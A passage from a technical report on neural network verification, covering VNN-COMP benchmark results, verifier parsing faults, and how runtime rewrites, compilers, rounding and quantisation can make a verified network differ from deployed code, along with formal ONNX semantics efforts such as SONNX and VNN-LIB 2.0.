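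The competition has an example of each case. For a benchmark on the stability of a small drone's controller, the designers trained a ReLU network to approximate the drone's motion, so that the file contains no trigonometric functions. A proof that the controller stabilises this approximation doesn't show that it stabilises the drone. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, verifiers check whether the outputs of an aircraft taxiing controller stay within a fixed distance of the outputs of a simpler, piecewise-linear model. If a verifier proves this, an engineer can use the simpler model for further analysis and allow for a difference of up to that distance.

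If the unsupported layer is at the end of the network, the engineer can sometimes remove it. A classifier's final Softmax doesn't change which score is highest, so a proof about the ranking still applies to the original network, apart from possible ties caused by rounding. A property about probabilities must be restated in terms of scores. With two classes, the first probability is at least 0.9 exactly when the first score exceeds the second by at least ln 9 (about 2.2), which the verifier can check without the Softmax. The engineer can also remove layers at the start, but the new input region must then contain every value that those layers could produce.

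The competition's YOLO benchmark, based on an object detector, covers only the network's raw outputs. The property requires at least one box to keep predicting the right object with enough confidence. The proof doesn't cover the filtering that software normally applies to these boxes before the rest of the system uses them.

The last option is to retrain the network without the difficult layer. The competition's vision transformer benchmark uses networks trained with batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, and with fewer layers. The YOLO benchmark replaces the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network. A third benchmark is based on a database index that uses one network to choose which of several others to run. Verifiers couldn't handle this choice, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to replace them all.

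A proof about a retrained network applies only to that network. This is fine if the team deploys the retrained network and tests it as thoroughly as the original. Retraining may also reduce accuracy. The two vision transformers label only about 60% and 62% of the test images correctly, though their small size and training method may explain much of that.

| Response | Does "holds" transfer to the original network? | What to record |
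|---|---|---|
| Reject the file | There is no verdict | Operator, opset and verifier version |
| Decompose the layer | Yes for real numbers, but rounding may differ | The identity and the conditions under which it holds |
| Over-approximate it | Yes, if the range contains every true output | The bounds, their input range and the treatment of rounding |
| Replace it with a similar layer | Only with a proven limit on the difference | Both layers, the limit and where it applies |
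| Cut the network | Only with an argument about the missing part | The node at the cut, the removed nodes and the argument |
| Retrain without the layer | No | Both files, the new training run and the new test results |

Assessors may struggle to tell how a tool handled an unsupported layer. A parser that rejects a layer prints an error, but one that substitutes another layer may print nothing, as in the leaky ReLU example. The published benchmark files also look like any other ONNX files, and only their descriptions mention the retraining.

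### How many tools could read each benchmark

VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks, but five of the tools have results for 13 or fewer of them.

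| Benchmark | Main contents of the networks | Tools with results |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected layers, ReLU | 13 |
| Vision transformer | Convolution, Softmax, batch normalisation | 6 |
| YOLO | Convolution, ReLU, sigmoid | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Convolution, ReLU, max pooling | 4 |
| Traffic signs | Convolution, sign function, max pooling, batch normalisation | 3 |

Missing operators explain only part of this, because the organisers also omit a tool from a benchmark's results if it timed out on every question. VGGNet16 contains only common layers, but it has 138 million parameters, so its size is probably the main obstacle. The traffic sign networks have fewer than two million parameters, and their sign function, which returns only −1 or 1 here, is a more likely reason for the low number. No tool proved any property of these networks. All points came from counterexamples, which a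 tool can find by running the network many times, even if it cannot calculate bounds for it.

Success in the competition also doesn't guarantee that a tool will read a new file correctly. Teams may choose settings for each benchmark, and NNV's developers say they adapted their approach this way, while NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had results for every benchmark and came second without an incorrect result. For its "holds" verdicts, having no incorrect result means only that no other tool produced a valid counterexample.

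### Replaying a counterexample

When a tool reports "violated", the organisers run the tool's counterexample input through the original ONNX file. For 2026 they specified ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12 on a CPU for this replay. They use the output from ONNX Runtime and ignore the output the tool reported.

In earlier years, a counterexample's input could lie slightly outside the permitted region. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changed the property being checked, so one verifier could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the region and allowed a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, with restrictions.

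Suppose the property is that the output stays below 1, so a counterexample needs an output of at least 1. The replay could then go as follows:

| Output in ONNX Runtime | Result for the tool | Does it refute another tool's "holds"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00002 | 10 points | Yes |
| 0.99995 | 10 points | No |
| 0.999 | Loses 150 points | No |

The middle row is a compromise. The organisers don't penalise the verifier, because it may have found a genuine violation of the real-valued network that rounding in ONNX Runtime hides. But they also don't use the reported violation against a tool that claims a proof. They acknowledge that results very close to the limit could still change with the details of the calculation. Specifying the software makes the results repeatable but doesn't settle which answer is right for other software.

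### Known faults and unexplained results

In February 2024, a user reported on Marabou's issue list that the tool's Python and C++ parsers disagreed about a test file with max pooling. The report was still open in early March. A team would have had a chance of noticing such a problem only if it used both versions of Marabou as a cross-check.

Another bug, described in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), affected how an unnamed open-source verifier handled the output condition. A robustness query usually lists one alternative for each wrong label, and the property is violated if any of them is possible. In one part of the program, the result for the last alternative could overwrite the earlier ones. If the network could confuse a cat with a dog but not with a horse, and the horse came last, the verifier could wrongly report "holds". The developers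 approved a fix. The network was translated correctly, so even a perfect comparison of g and h would have missed the bug.

The competition's incorrect results are harder to interpret because the published totals don't show what caused them. On safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, NeuralSAT had 86 of its 94 incorrect results and nnenum had 54 of its 58. This concentration suggests a common cause, which could be a translation error, a problem with the output format or inputs that fell just outside the region under the new rule.

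On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported "holds" on all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123. ACT won the benchmark despite finishing tenth overall. It may have a better method for these networks, but the designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed nearly all questions with known counterexamples. No other tool found a counterexample, so all of ACT's verdicts earned full points.

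### Why replay cannot test a "holds" verdict

A "holds" verdict comes with no input that can be rerun to check it. Running the network on some inputs from the region can disprove the verdict but can't confirm it.

Random tests are especially weak when violations are rare. If a fraction p of the region violates the property, n independent random inputs will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If one millionth of the region violates the property, 10,000 tests will all miss it with a probability of about 99%. SobolBox, the 2026 entrant that estimates output ranges from samples, received credit for nine "holds" verdicts on the image generator benchmark, although its method can't prove them. No other tool had more than eight. SobolBox still lost all its points on that benchmark because two of its other answers counted as incorrect.

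Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. SoundnessBench has planted counterexamples, and SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles whose solutions its designer knows. But SoundnessBench deliberately uses only operators that most verifiers support, and SAT ReLU contains only fully connected layers and ReLUs. Both can expose faulty reasoning in a verifier, but they hardly test how its parser reads average pooling, Softmax or Resize, where silent changes to the model are more likely.

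A more direct test checks that the values the network produces lie within the bounds that the verifier calculates during verification. ACT includes such a check, which runs the network on sample inputs and looks for values outside the bounds. This kind of check can miss a parsing error if it runs the verifier's own copy of the network. For the leaky ReLU misread as a ReLU, the verifier calculates that outputs on [−1, 1] lie between 0 and 1. ONNX Runtime returns −0.1 for the input −1, which reveals the error because it is outside the bounds. The verifier's own copy returns 0, so the check passes despite the error.

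## From the verified file to the code that runs

Engineers produce the deployed code d without using the verifier's internal representation h. They may load the ONNX file into a runtime, compile the network for a particular chip or generate C code, and they often reduce the precision of the numbers. Any of these steps can change the function after the verifier has read the file.

### Runtimes that rewrite the graph on loading

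ONNX Runtime normally rewrites a file's graph before running it. Its developers sort these rewrites into basic, extended and layout levels. The rewrites include removing redundant nodes, fusing several nodes into one and changing how tensors are arranged. The runtime can make these changes each time it loads the file, or make them once and save the new graph.

The default setting switches on every level of rewriting, according to the *onnxruntime.SessionOptions Guide*, a reference page for yobx, a Python package that wraps ONNX Runtime. Another setting switches all rewrites off, so the model runs exactly as exported. The guide recommends this setting for finding out whether a rewrite caused a wrong result.

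ONNX Runtime's *ORT Format Model Runtime Optimization* describes the basic rewrites as semantics-preserving "as a rule" and says they produce a valid ONNX graph. This description doesn't cover the other two levels. According to the same page, converting an ONNX file to ORT format, the runtime's own file format, applies the basic rewrites by default, and the converter can also store further rewrites for later use. A product that ships an ORT file therefore contains a different graph from the one the verifier read.

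The default also affects anyone who uses ONNX Runtime as the reference for g, because they are usually comparing the parser's outputs with those of a rewritten graph. Running the file twice, with rewrites on and off, separates the effect of the rewrites from that of the parser. A team can also save the rewritten graph, verify that file, and deploy it with further rewriting switched off. This works best with the basic level of rewriting, because a verifier may not recognise the fused operators that the higher levels create.

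### One sum with two answers

Like many rewrites made before verification, many of these changes alter only the rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but just above that only the even ones. The number 16,777,217 falls halfway between two representable values, and the usual rounding rule turns it into 16,777,216. So in 32-bit arithmetic

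(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) = 1.

Over the real numbers both sums are 1, and in 64-bit arithmetic both come out as 1 too.

Suppose a neuron computes this sum and the property is that its output is at least 0.5. A verifier that uses real numbers correctly proves the property for its own model. Deployed code that uses 32-bit numbers and adds from left to right returns 0, which violates the property even though every tool read the file correctly.

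ONNX doesn't fix the order in which a neuron adds its products, so the order can depend on the processor, the software library and the batch size. On parallel hardware, it can also vary between runs. Trained networks rarely contain numbers as unbalanced as those in the example, so the output usually differs only slightly.

### What compilers change

A deep-learning compiler translates a network into code for a particular processor. To save time it fuses operators and reorders arithmetic. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example from TVM:

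((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 becomes 0.1x + 0.2.

The two expressions are equal over the real numbers, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic they differ at x = 50,000,000. Near 5,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.5 apart. The original code adds 0.3 to 5,000,000 and rounds up to 5,000,000.5. It then subtracts 0.1, and the result rounds back to 5,000,000.5. The fused code adds 0.2 and rounds down to 5,000,000.

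Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with TVM, PyTorch's compiler and ONNX Runtime, each on a CPU and on a graphics processor (GPU). In all 18 combinations, the compiled network's outputs differed from the original's on a sample of 100 test images, but no predicted label changed. They reported that the largest differences were between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, but 10⁻¹² looks too small for 32-bit outputs of ordinary size. The published values are logarithms, and if they are natural rather than base-10 logarithms, the largest difference was about 0.0016.

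In a second experiment, the team deliberately searched for disagreements. They took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, compiled them with PyTorch's compiler, and adjusted photographs until a model's two highest scores were almost equal. In 31 models they found inputs whose label changed after compilation, and the change persisted in at least 80% of trials when they randomised the less important pixels.

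These inputs are artificial near-ties, so the 31% isn't a failure rate for ordinary photographs. But a robustness proof also covers artificial inputs, and a result of "holds" alone doesn't show whether the proof's margin was large enough to rule out near-ties.

### Compiler faults and how visible they are

The most recent measurements are in *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint on two compilers, PyTorch's TorchInductor and NVIDIA's TensorRT. The researchers generated random variations of a given input and checked whether the compiled network gave each one the same label as the original network. They then used a statistical test to judge whether the two networks disagreed on more than one variation in 1,000, with at most a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a compiled network that exceeded this limit.

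Of 840 such checks, 817 accepted the compiled network, 4 rejected it and 19 were inconclusive. The median check needed about 13,300 variations. With a stricter limit of one in 10,000, the results depended heavily on the network and on the size of the variations. A ResNet-18 classifier compiled with TorchInductor passed for only 1 of 50 inputs, but for all 50 when the team halved the size of the variations.

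An accepted network may still disagree with the original on up to 0.1% of the variations, so even the 817 acceptances don't show that a proof about one version holds for the other. They do make large, widespread changes around those inputs unlikely.

Li and colleagues also reproduced two documented faults in Torch-TensorRT, which compiles PyTorch models for TensorRT, and planted an artificial one.

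| Compiled network | Test predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation compiled as nearest-neighbour | 52 of 10,000 |
| The same network with the fault fixed | 0 of 10,000 |
| Linear layer miscompiled in a vision transformer, 16-bit | 1,942 of 10,000 |
| The same network with a workaround | 3 of 10,000 |
| One layer's weights changed by 2% | 0 of 1,000 |
| One layer's weights changed by 20% | 1 of 1,000 |
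| One layer's weights changed by 120% | 18 of 1,000 |

In the first fault, the compiler used the nearest-neighbour rule instead of bilinear interpolation to compute image values between pixels. At a point 40% of the way from a pixel of 0 to a pixel of 1, bilinear interpolation gives 0.4 and the nearest-neighbour rule gives 0. A verifier that read the network correctly could prove that this value is at least 0.3, but the compiled code would violate that property. Yet the fault changed only about one test prediction in 200.

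The planted fault, a 2% error in a layer's weights, imitates a constant that a compiler has folded slightly wrongly. Such an error could easily exceed the margin of a robustness proof, but it left all 1,000 test predictions unchanged. Li and colleagues still detected it by sampling around the inputs, where the rate of disagreement rose from 2.5 to 3.8 in 10,000. Measuring that increase took four million samples per version.

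Changing only the batch size occasionally changed a label. When the team ran inputs one at a time under TensorRT instead of in batches of 256, 4 of 25,088 labels changed for one network and 1 of 25,600 for another. TensorRT chooses its low-level routines according to batch size. An assessor who accepts test results for a compiled network therefore needs to know the batch size as well as the compiler version.

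### Rounding that defeated a proof

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a robustness proof. Other researchers had seen verifiers give occasional wrong answers, but Jia and Rinard knew of no earlier attempt to produce such failures systematically.

They used two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour images, and MIPVerify, a verifier that turns the question of whether an image is robust into an optimisation problem. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. With the verifier's help, they then found an input in the verified region for which the correct label barely led, and changed its pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, staying inside the region, until PyTorch returned a different label.

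PyTorch can compute a convolution in several ways, and Jia and Rinard tried five of them on 32 images from each dataset. They found counterexamples to "holds" verdicts in 82 of the 320 cases.

| Implementation of the convolution | Proofs defeated, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 18 |
| CPU, default | 15 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 8 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 9 |
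| GPU, Winograd | 32 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, and half of the proofs did not hold for it. Although all five implementations had the same weights and mathematical definition, a proof could hold for one and fail for another.

Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the risk for ordinary images is lower than 82 in 320. The experiment also mixes two sources of error. MIPVerify's solver itself uses floating-point arithmetic, so some of the proofs may have been wrong even for the real-valued network.

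CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, did better because its bounds were looser. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, whose tiny remaining margins were narrower than its over-approximation. Jia and Rinard could still make it give a wrong result with a network built for the purpose, because CROWN merged layers whose ReLUs were always active, and the merged weights rounded differently from the separate layers in PyTorch.

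Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 to allow for rounding error, because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than this allowance. They ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. Bounds derived for a plain sum of products may not hold for Winograd convolution or for hardware that uses 16-bit numbers.

### Sound for the model, unsound for the product

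Some verifiers carefully track their own rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that this doesn't ensure that the verifier's bounds hold for the deployed code. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-valued network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed code can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness.

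For example, adding 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives exactly 2. A verifier that accounts for rounding and adds in this order has no rounding error to include, so it reports lower and upper bounds of 2, which are also correct in real arithmetic. If the deployed code starts with 16,777,216 and then adds the 1s, rounding discards each 1 and the code returns 0, which is outside the bounds.

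Szász and colleagues built such sums into a digit classifier so that an unexpected result switched the network to wrong answers. Its accuracy was 98.11% in the intended setting and 0.11% in the other. The result of one kind of sum depends on precision, and the results of three depend on the order of addition. They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Verifier configurations that covered it | Tested deployments that gave wrong answers |
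|---|---|---|
| Precision (32 or 64 bits) | 0 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 10 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

Each of the eight deployments used one of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. On a GPU with PyTorch, the network with the easiest version gave wrong outputs for single images but correct outputs for batches of ten.

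No tested deployment triggered the hardest version. Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure of the verifiers, arguing that nobody can list every order of operations a complex system might use. That standard seems right for a network from an untrusted supplier who may have planted such a sum, but it is stricter than necessary for a team that trained its own network and runs it on one processor with a fixed order.

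According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows the same order of operations as the deployed code, with the same precision and rounding rules. When the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. They prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find these orders, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

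They offer no verifier that meets their standard. Their results also say little about how often a network without planted sums would fail.

### Quantisation

Quantised networks store their weights and intermediate results in fewer bits. FP16 and BF16 are 16-bit floating-point formats. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart in FP16 and 0.008 apart in BF16, compared with 0.0000001 in the 32-bit format, FP32. Integer formats such as INT8 store each value as a whole number of fixed-size steps.

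Quantisation changes the function itself, because it replaces the weights with rounded values. With a quantisation step of 0.25, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.25. For inputs between 1.9 and 2.1, the original neuron 0.3x returns at least 0.57, so a verifier can prove that the output stays above 0.55. The quantised neuron 0.25x returns at most 0.525 on these inputs, so the property fails for all of them.

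A team can avoid this by verifying the quantised network instead of the original. Integers make that easier in one respect, because adding them in any order gives the same answer as long as no result overflows. The sum with 16,777,216, for example, always comes out as 1. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend quantised networks as one way to make the verifier's arithmetic match the product's. The quantised d differs more from the trained f than ordinary 32-bit code does, but a verifier can model it exactly. The team also has to test the quantised network's accuracy again.

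### Four levels of meaning

How closely deployed code has to match the trained network depends on how much of the calculation the model's description specifies. Valot and colleagues, the team from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, developed four levels of description for the Machine Learning Model Description (MLMD), each adding detail to the one before. Draft aviation guidance places the MLMD between the trained model and its implementation.

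| Level | What the description fixes | Result of (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 |
|---|---|---|
| SL0, mathematical | Functions on real numbers or integers | 1 |
| SL1, machine numbers | Number formats and what happens outside their range | 0 or 1 in FP32, depending on the order |
| SL2, order of operations | The sequence of elementary steps, and the approximations for functions such as exp | 0, if each step rounds to FP32 |
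| SL3, execution | Registers, arithmetic units and rounding rules | 0, or 1 if a wider register holds the intermediate sum |

The same C code can give different results on two processors (last row) because some processors keep an intermediate result in a register with extra digits and round it only when they move it to memory. A C programmer can force the rounding by declaring the result's variable `volatile`, which makes the program store it in memory each time.

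Other processors multiply and add in one step with a single rounding. On these processors, the fused expression 0.1x + 0.2 from the TVM example returns 5,000,000.5 instead of 5,000,000. The 32-bit version of 0.1 is slightly larger than one tenth, and the single rounding keeps enough of that excess that the sum rounds up.

Valot and colleagues place ONNX at the mathematical level, with some details missing. It falls short of SL1 because its overflow rules are incomplete. Each exporter and code generator makes its own choices where ONNX leaves details unspecified.

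Matching at SL3 means the product reproduces the trained network's predictions bit for bit. The team would then have no difference to justify, but it would have to reproduce the behaviour of one version of the training framework on a very different processor. Valot and colleagues propose tolerating a small difference and calculating how large it can be.

### The error budget

Suppose the trained network f already meets a requirement that its mean absolute error be at most R. Let A be its mean absolute error on the test samples, and let E be the largest difference between its outputs and those of the deployed network d on the same samples. The deployed network's mean absolute error is then at most A + E, because no output changes by more than E. It therefore also meets the requirement as long as E is at most R − A.

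One of Valot and colleagues' two networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its mean absolute error is 0.053 and the limit is 0.07, which leaves a margin of 0.017 for any error the implementation adds. They repeat this calculation for eight measures and use the strictest result. For this network, the strictest result comes from R², the share of the variation in the true values that the network explains. R² must be at least 0.83, the trained network reaches 0.841, and the permitted difference is 0.008.

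Classifiers need another method because accuracy doesn't change smoothly with the scores. The team would try several values of E, compute the lowest accuracy each could cause, and read the permitted difference from the table. For object detectors, they would do the same by shifting the corners of the predicted boxes.

With this budget, the people who trained the network calculate the permitted difference. The people who implement it only have to compare two sets of outputs, and don't need the true values or the accuracy measures.

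The published formula for the mean squared error, however, understates the possible increase. It gives a limit of E² + 2E|b|, where b is the trained network's mean signed error. The formula fails because positive and negative errors cancel in b but not in the mean squared error. Suppose the true values are 0 and 0 and the trained network returns 0.1 and −0.1, so b is 0. If the deployed network returns 0.11 and −0.11, E is 0.01 and the formula's limit is 0.0001. The mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.0121, an increase of 0.0021.

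Replacing |b| with the mean absolute error makes the formula safe. This also changes the R² limit, which depends on the same formula. With the paper's rounded figures, the permitted difference falls from 0.008 to about 0.003. For the second network, which estimates loads on an aircraft, it falls from 0.015 to about 0.003.

### What the code generators needed

Valot and colleagues built both networks as 32-bit models in Keras and exported them to ONNX. They write that they always had to adapt the exported file, by script or by hand, before giving it to a code generator, because the generators supported only some ONNX operators and settings.

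The load estimator is a network of three fully connected layers with ReLUs. After these changes, two open-source generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, could turn it into C code.

The weight estimator was harder to convert because neither generator supported the LSTM operator. The network has three LSTM layers, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. The team rebuilt it by hand in SCADE, a modelling tool for safety-critical software, and generated the C code from that model. Because a person had translated the ONNX file, the comparison of outputs had to detect translation mistakes as well as rounding differences.

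They ran all the C code on an NXP T1042, a processor for embedded systems, after compiling it without optimisation. Compiling this way avoids many of the reorderings described above, but the results don't apply to the same code compiled with optimisation, which a product might need for speed.

### How far the deployed outputs moved

The team compared the outputs with those of the Keras models on 4,288 samples for the LSTM network and 2,000 for the load estimator. They tested the reduced-precision versions in a modified ONNX Runtime on an Intel server, so those rows show the effect of the number formats, not of the embedded processor. "Fails" means that a version did not meet the limits in the paper.

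| Version | LSTM network, limit 0.008 | Load estimator, limit 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, generated C on the embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| FP32, ONNX Runtime | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
| FP16 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| BF16 | 0.02, fails | 0.01, fails |
| INT16 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| INT14 | 0.002 | 0.01, fails |
| INT12 | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |
| INT10 | 0.03, fails | 0.1, fails |

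The generated C code passes despite the flaw in the formula, because its largest difference is several thousand times smaller than even the corrected limit of 0.003. The flaw does matter for the LSTM network in FP16, whose difference of 0.003 is too close to the corrected limit to tell whether the network passes.

A 64-bit version of the LSTM network differed from the original Keras model by 0.0000006, almost as much as the 32-bit versions did. The Keras model had rounded to 32 bits, and a more exact calculation doesn't repeat that rounding.

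The load estimator has the simpler structure and the looser published limit, yet it failed with 14-bit integers where the LSTM network passed. A team therefore can't assume that a number format that works for one network will work for another that looks easier. The entries of 0.01 are odd because they are below the limit of 0.015. The paper gives only one significant digit, so the true values may lie just above the limit.

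All these figures are maxima over test samples, so they give a lower bound on the largest difference in the input space but no upper bound. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may not be the right sample for checking an implementation, and they suggest either proving that the difference stays within the permitted limit or bounding the probability that it exceeds that limit. The LSTM network takes 20 measurements at each of 16 time steps, and 4,288 points cover far too little of a 320-dimensional region to transfer a "holds" verdict to the C code.

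## Formal definitions of the network's meaning

Showing that a translation is faithful is hard when the ONNX file has no exact meaning. Three projects try to supply one. SONNX writes precise definitions of ONNX's operators. VNN-LIB 2.0 defines the meaning of a verification query about a network, independently of the operators' definitions. TorchLean defines the network inside a proof assistant and uses that same definition both to run the network and to calculate bounds. None covers every step from the trained model f to the deployed code d.

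### SONNX and its restricted profile

SONNX (Safe ONNX) is a working group within the ONNX community. Roy and colleagues write that it formed in 2024 to develop the semantics of part of ONNX. Airbus and a French research institute lead it, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's internship notice *Élaboration d’un environnement de simulation d’applications LET distribuées* (2025). *Dependable AI*, from the software company Critical Software, also lists Thales, ONERA, the research organisation CEA, the University of Minho and Critical Software as members.

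The group is writing a profile, which is a subset of a standard with extra rules. Jenn describes the aim as meeting industrial and safety requirements without diverging from ONNX, so a file that follows the profile should still be an ordinary ONNX file that existing tools can read. The rules restrict the inputs and attributes of each operator, and the operator's specification lists these restrictions alongside ONNX's own.

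Suppose the profile required every average-pooling node to set `count_include_pad` explicitly. A checker could then reject any file that omits the attribute, so the opposite defaults of PyTorch and ONNX could no longer change the function unnoticed. The rule would exclude no network, because an exporter can always write the attribute. Banning branches or variable input sizes would also simplify the semantics, but some teams would have to redesign their networks.

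### From a description of addition to C code

Critical Software and its partners describe their method in a paper for the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV). The paper's companion repository, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, has a folder for each operator. The formal part uses Why3, a platform where developers write a program along with statements about what it does, and automatic provers try to prove those statements.

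Addition is the easiest operator to follow.

| Level | What it contains | How it leads to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Informal specification | A description in words, a formula and examples | A person reads it and writes the Why3 version |
| Abstract Why3 specification | The mathematical result, without memory or loops | A proof links it to the concrete program |
| Concrete Why3 program | Loops over arrays in a layout that C can use | Why3 generates C from it |
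| C code | Ordinary source files | gcc, a C compiler, checks the syntax |

For the addition of two tensors A and B with two rows and three columns, the informal specification would describe the result C as the sums of corresponding elements, give the formula C[i,j] = A[i,j] + B[i,j], and add a numerical example. The description helps a reader understand the operator, the formula removes ambiguity, and the example can expose a misreading of the formula. ONNX also allows broadcasting in additions, so a specification has to define or exclude it.

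An abstract tensor has a shape and a value at each index. The concrete program stores those values in a one-dimensional array, which the repository arranges in row-major order. Element [i,j] of a 2×3 tensor is at position 3i + j, so element [1,2] is at position 5. The proof must show that when the program ends, position 3i + j holds A[i,j] + B[i,j] for every row and column. If the loop stopped one step early, position 5 would hold no result and the proof would fail. The concrete program refines the abstract specification when every result it produces is one that the specification allows.

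The number type also matters. Mathematical integers have no largest value, but adding 1 to the largest 64-bit signed integer gives a result that doesn't fit in 64 bits. A refinement proof must exclude such inputs or define what happens. The repository's proofs use a floating-point type defined in the repository, so they cover rounding only as far as that type models it.

For convolution, even the informal part improves on ONNX's page, which has no formula and leaves open whether the operator reverses its filter. A formula settles this because it specifies which weight multiplies which input. The concrete level also fixes the order in which the products are added, because it uses a loop. This brings it close to the third of the four levels of description that Valot and colleagues distinguish (SL2), whereas ONNX hardly reaches the first.

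Several steps are still trusted rather than proved. No prover can check that the abstract specification matches the informal one, because the informal one is written in natural language. To generate C code, Why3 relies on driver files that map its constructs to C. The gcc check shows only that the generated code compiles, and an optimising compiler may later reorder the arithmetic. Some proofs also need manual steps in Why3's editor, so a reviewer needs the specified version of Why3 and the recorded steps to repeat them.

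### How much of a network the SONNX proofs cover

The operators listed in the repository include addition, sigmoid, convolution and matrix multiplication. Critical Software reports a proof that the low-level implementation refines the high-level specification, and a demonstration that the method can verify properties of whole networks, such as robustness.

The only network in the repository is a logistic regression, which passes one weighted sum through a sigmoid. Robustness is easy to prove for such a model. If the weights are 2 and −1 and each input may change by up to 0.1, the sum changes by at most 0.3. A sum of 0.5 then stays at or above 0.2, which keeps the sigmoid above 0.5, so the predicted class can't change. The example shows that a robustness proof can start from the operators' formal definitions, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on a network with thousands of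 ReLUs.

A network's graph also needs a formal meaning, which a second paper from the group defines. In an ONNX graph, each node must run after the nodes that feed it. If two nodes read the same input and a third adds their results, either of the first two may run first. The paper gives a non-deterministic high-level semantics and a deterministic low-level implementation, and the researchers proved that the implementation computes what the semantics prescribes.

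In *Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, the students Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro used Frama-C, an analysis tool for C programs, to prove that generated C code based on the Why3 specifications satisfies a contract for each operator. A contract states what an operator requires of its inputs and guarantees about its result. At an earlier stage, Sá and colleagues had proved only memory safety for two operators, Clip and Where, and listed the lack of a proof of mathematical accuracy as a limitation. By the end, they had contracts for nine operators and full functional proofs for Clip, Where and matrix multiplication.

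The students also proved all 325 goals for LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. The proof uses only the operators' contracts, not their code. It shows that if each operator satisfies its contract, the network never reads or writes outside its memory, its 27 intermediate buffers never overlap, and the shapes fit from layer to layer. It doesn't show that LeNet-5 computes the right scores. The proof doesn't cover the element-by-element arithmetic of convolution, so it would still hold if a convolution reversed its filter. The students list this arithmetic and rounding as future work.

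The project also shows that a formal definition can be incomplete. ONNX's Reshape operator accepts two special values in the target shape. A 0 normally copies a dimension from the input, and −1 marks a dimension for the operator to calculate, so a tensor of shape (2, 3, 4) with the target (0, −1) becomes (2, 12). The students' first contract ignored −1 and the attribute that changes the meaning of 0, and they had to rewrite it. Provers can't detect this kind of omission because they check the code only against the contract they are given.

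Roy and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the group had announced no release date for the profile, and Critical Software's announcement of the two papers doesn't give one either. Work on individual operators continues. IRT Saint Exupéry advertised an internship for March to August 2026 to specify further operators, prove their properties, generate C and OCaml code, test that code against the specifications, and integrate it into Aidge, the platform whose importer failed to recognise some average-pooling layers. Projects can study and reuse the draft specifications, but they can't yet claim conformity to a released profile.

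### How VNN-LIB 2.0 does without a definition of ONNX

VNN-LIB 2.0 starts from the query. A VNN-LIB query refers to a network in another file, whose format has no formal semantics and keeps changing. SMT-LIB, the corresponding language for general logic solvers, avoids this problem because its queries contain everything the solver needs.

Roy and colleagues solve this with what they call a network theory, a list of the things a model format must supply before a query about it has a meaning. The format has to provide:

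- its number types, such as float32, and the set of values that each type contains;
- a representation of tensors and models, with a way to refer to the output of any node;
- rules that decide the type and shape of a model's inputs and outputs, and whether two models have the same structure;
- the function that a model computes at each output;
- the meaning of comparison and arithmetic on the format's numbers.

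The definition of VNN-LIB uses these items without specifying them, much as the expression 2a is precise without a value for a. A query is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true when the output variables take the values that the theory's function returns. This definition is complete for any theory, so Roy and colleagues can reason about the language without defining any ONNX operator.

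The Softmax example shows how inserting a different theory changes the result of a query. If the query requires an output below 0.4, every input in the region is an answer under a theory for opset 11, and none is under a theory for opset 13. The query's text is the same in both cases, and it has an exact meaning under each theory.

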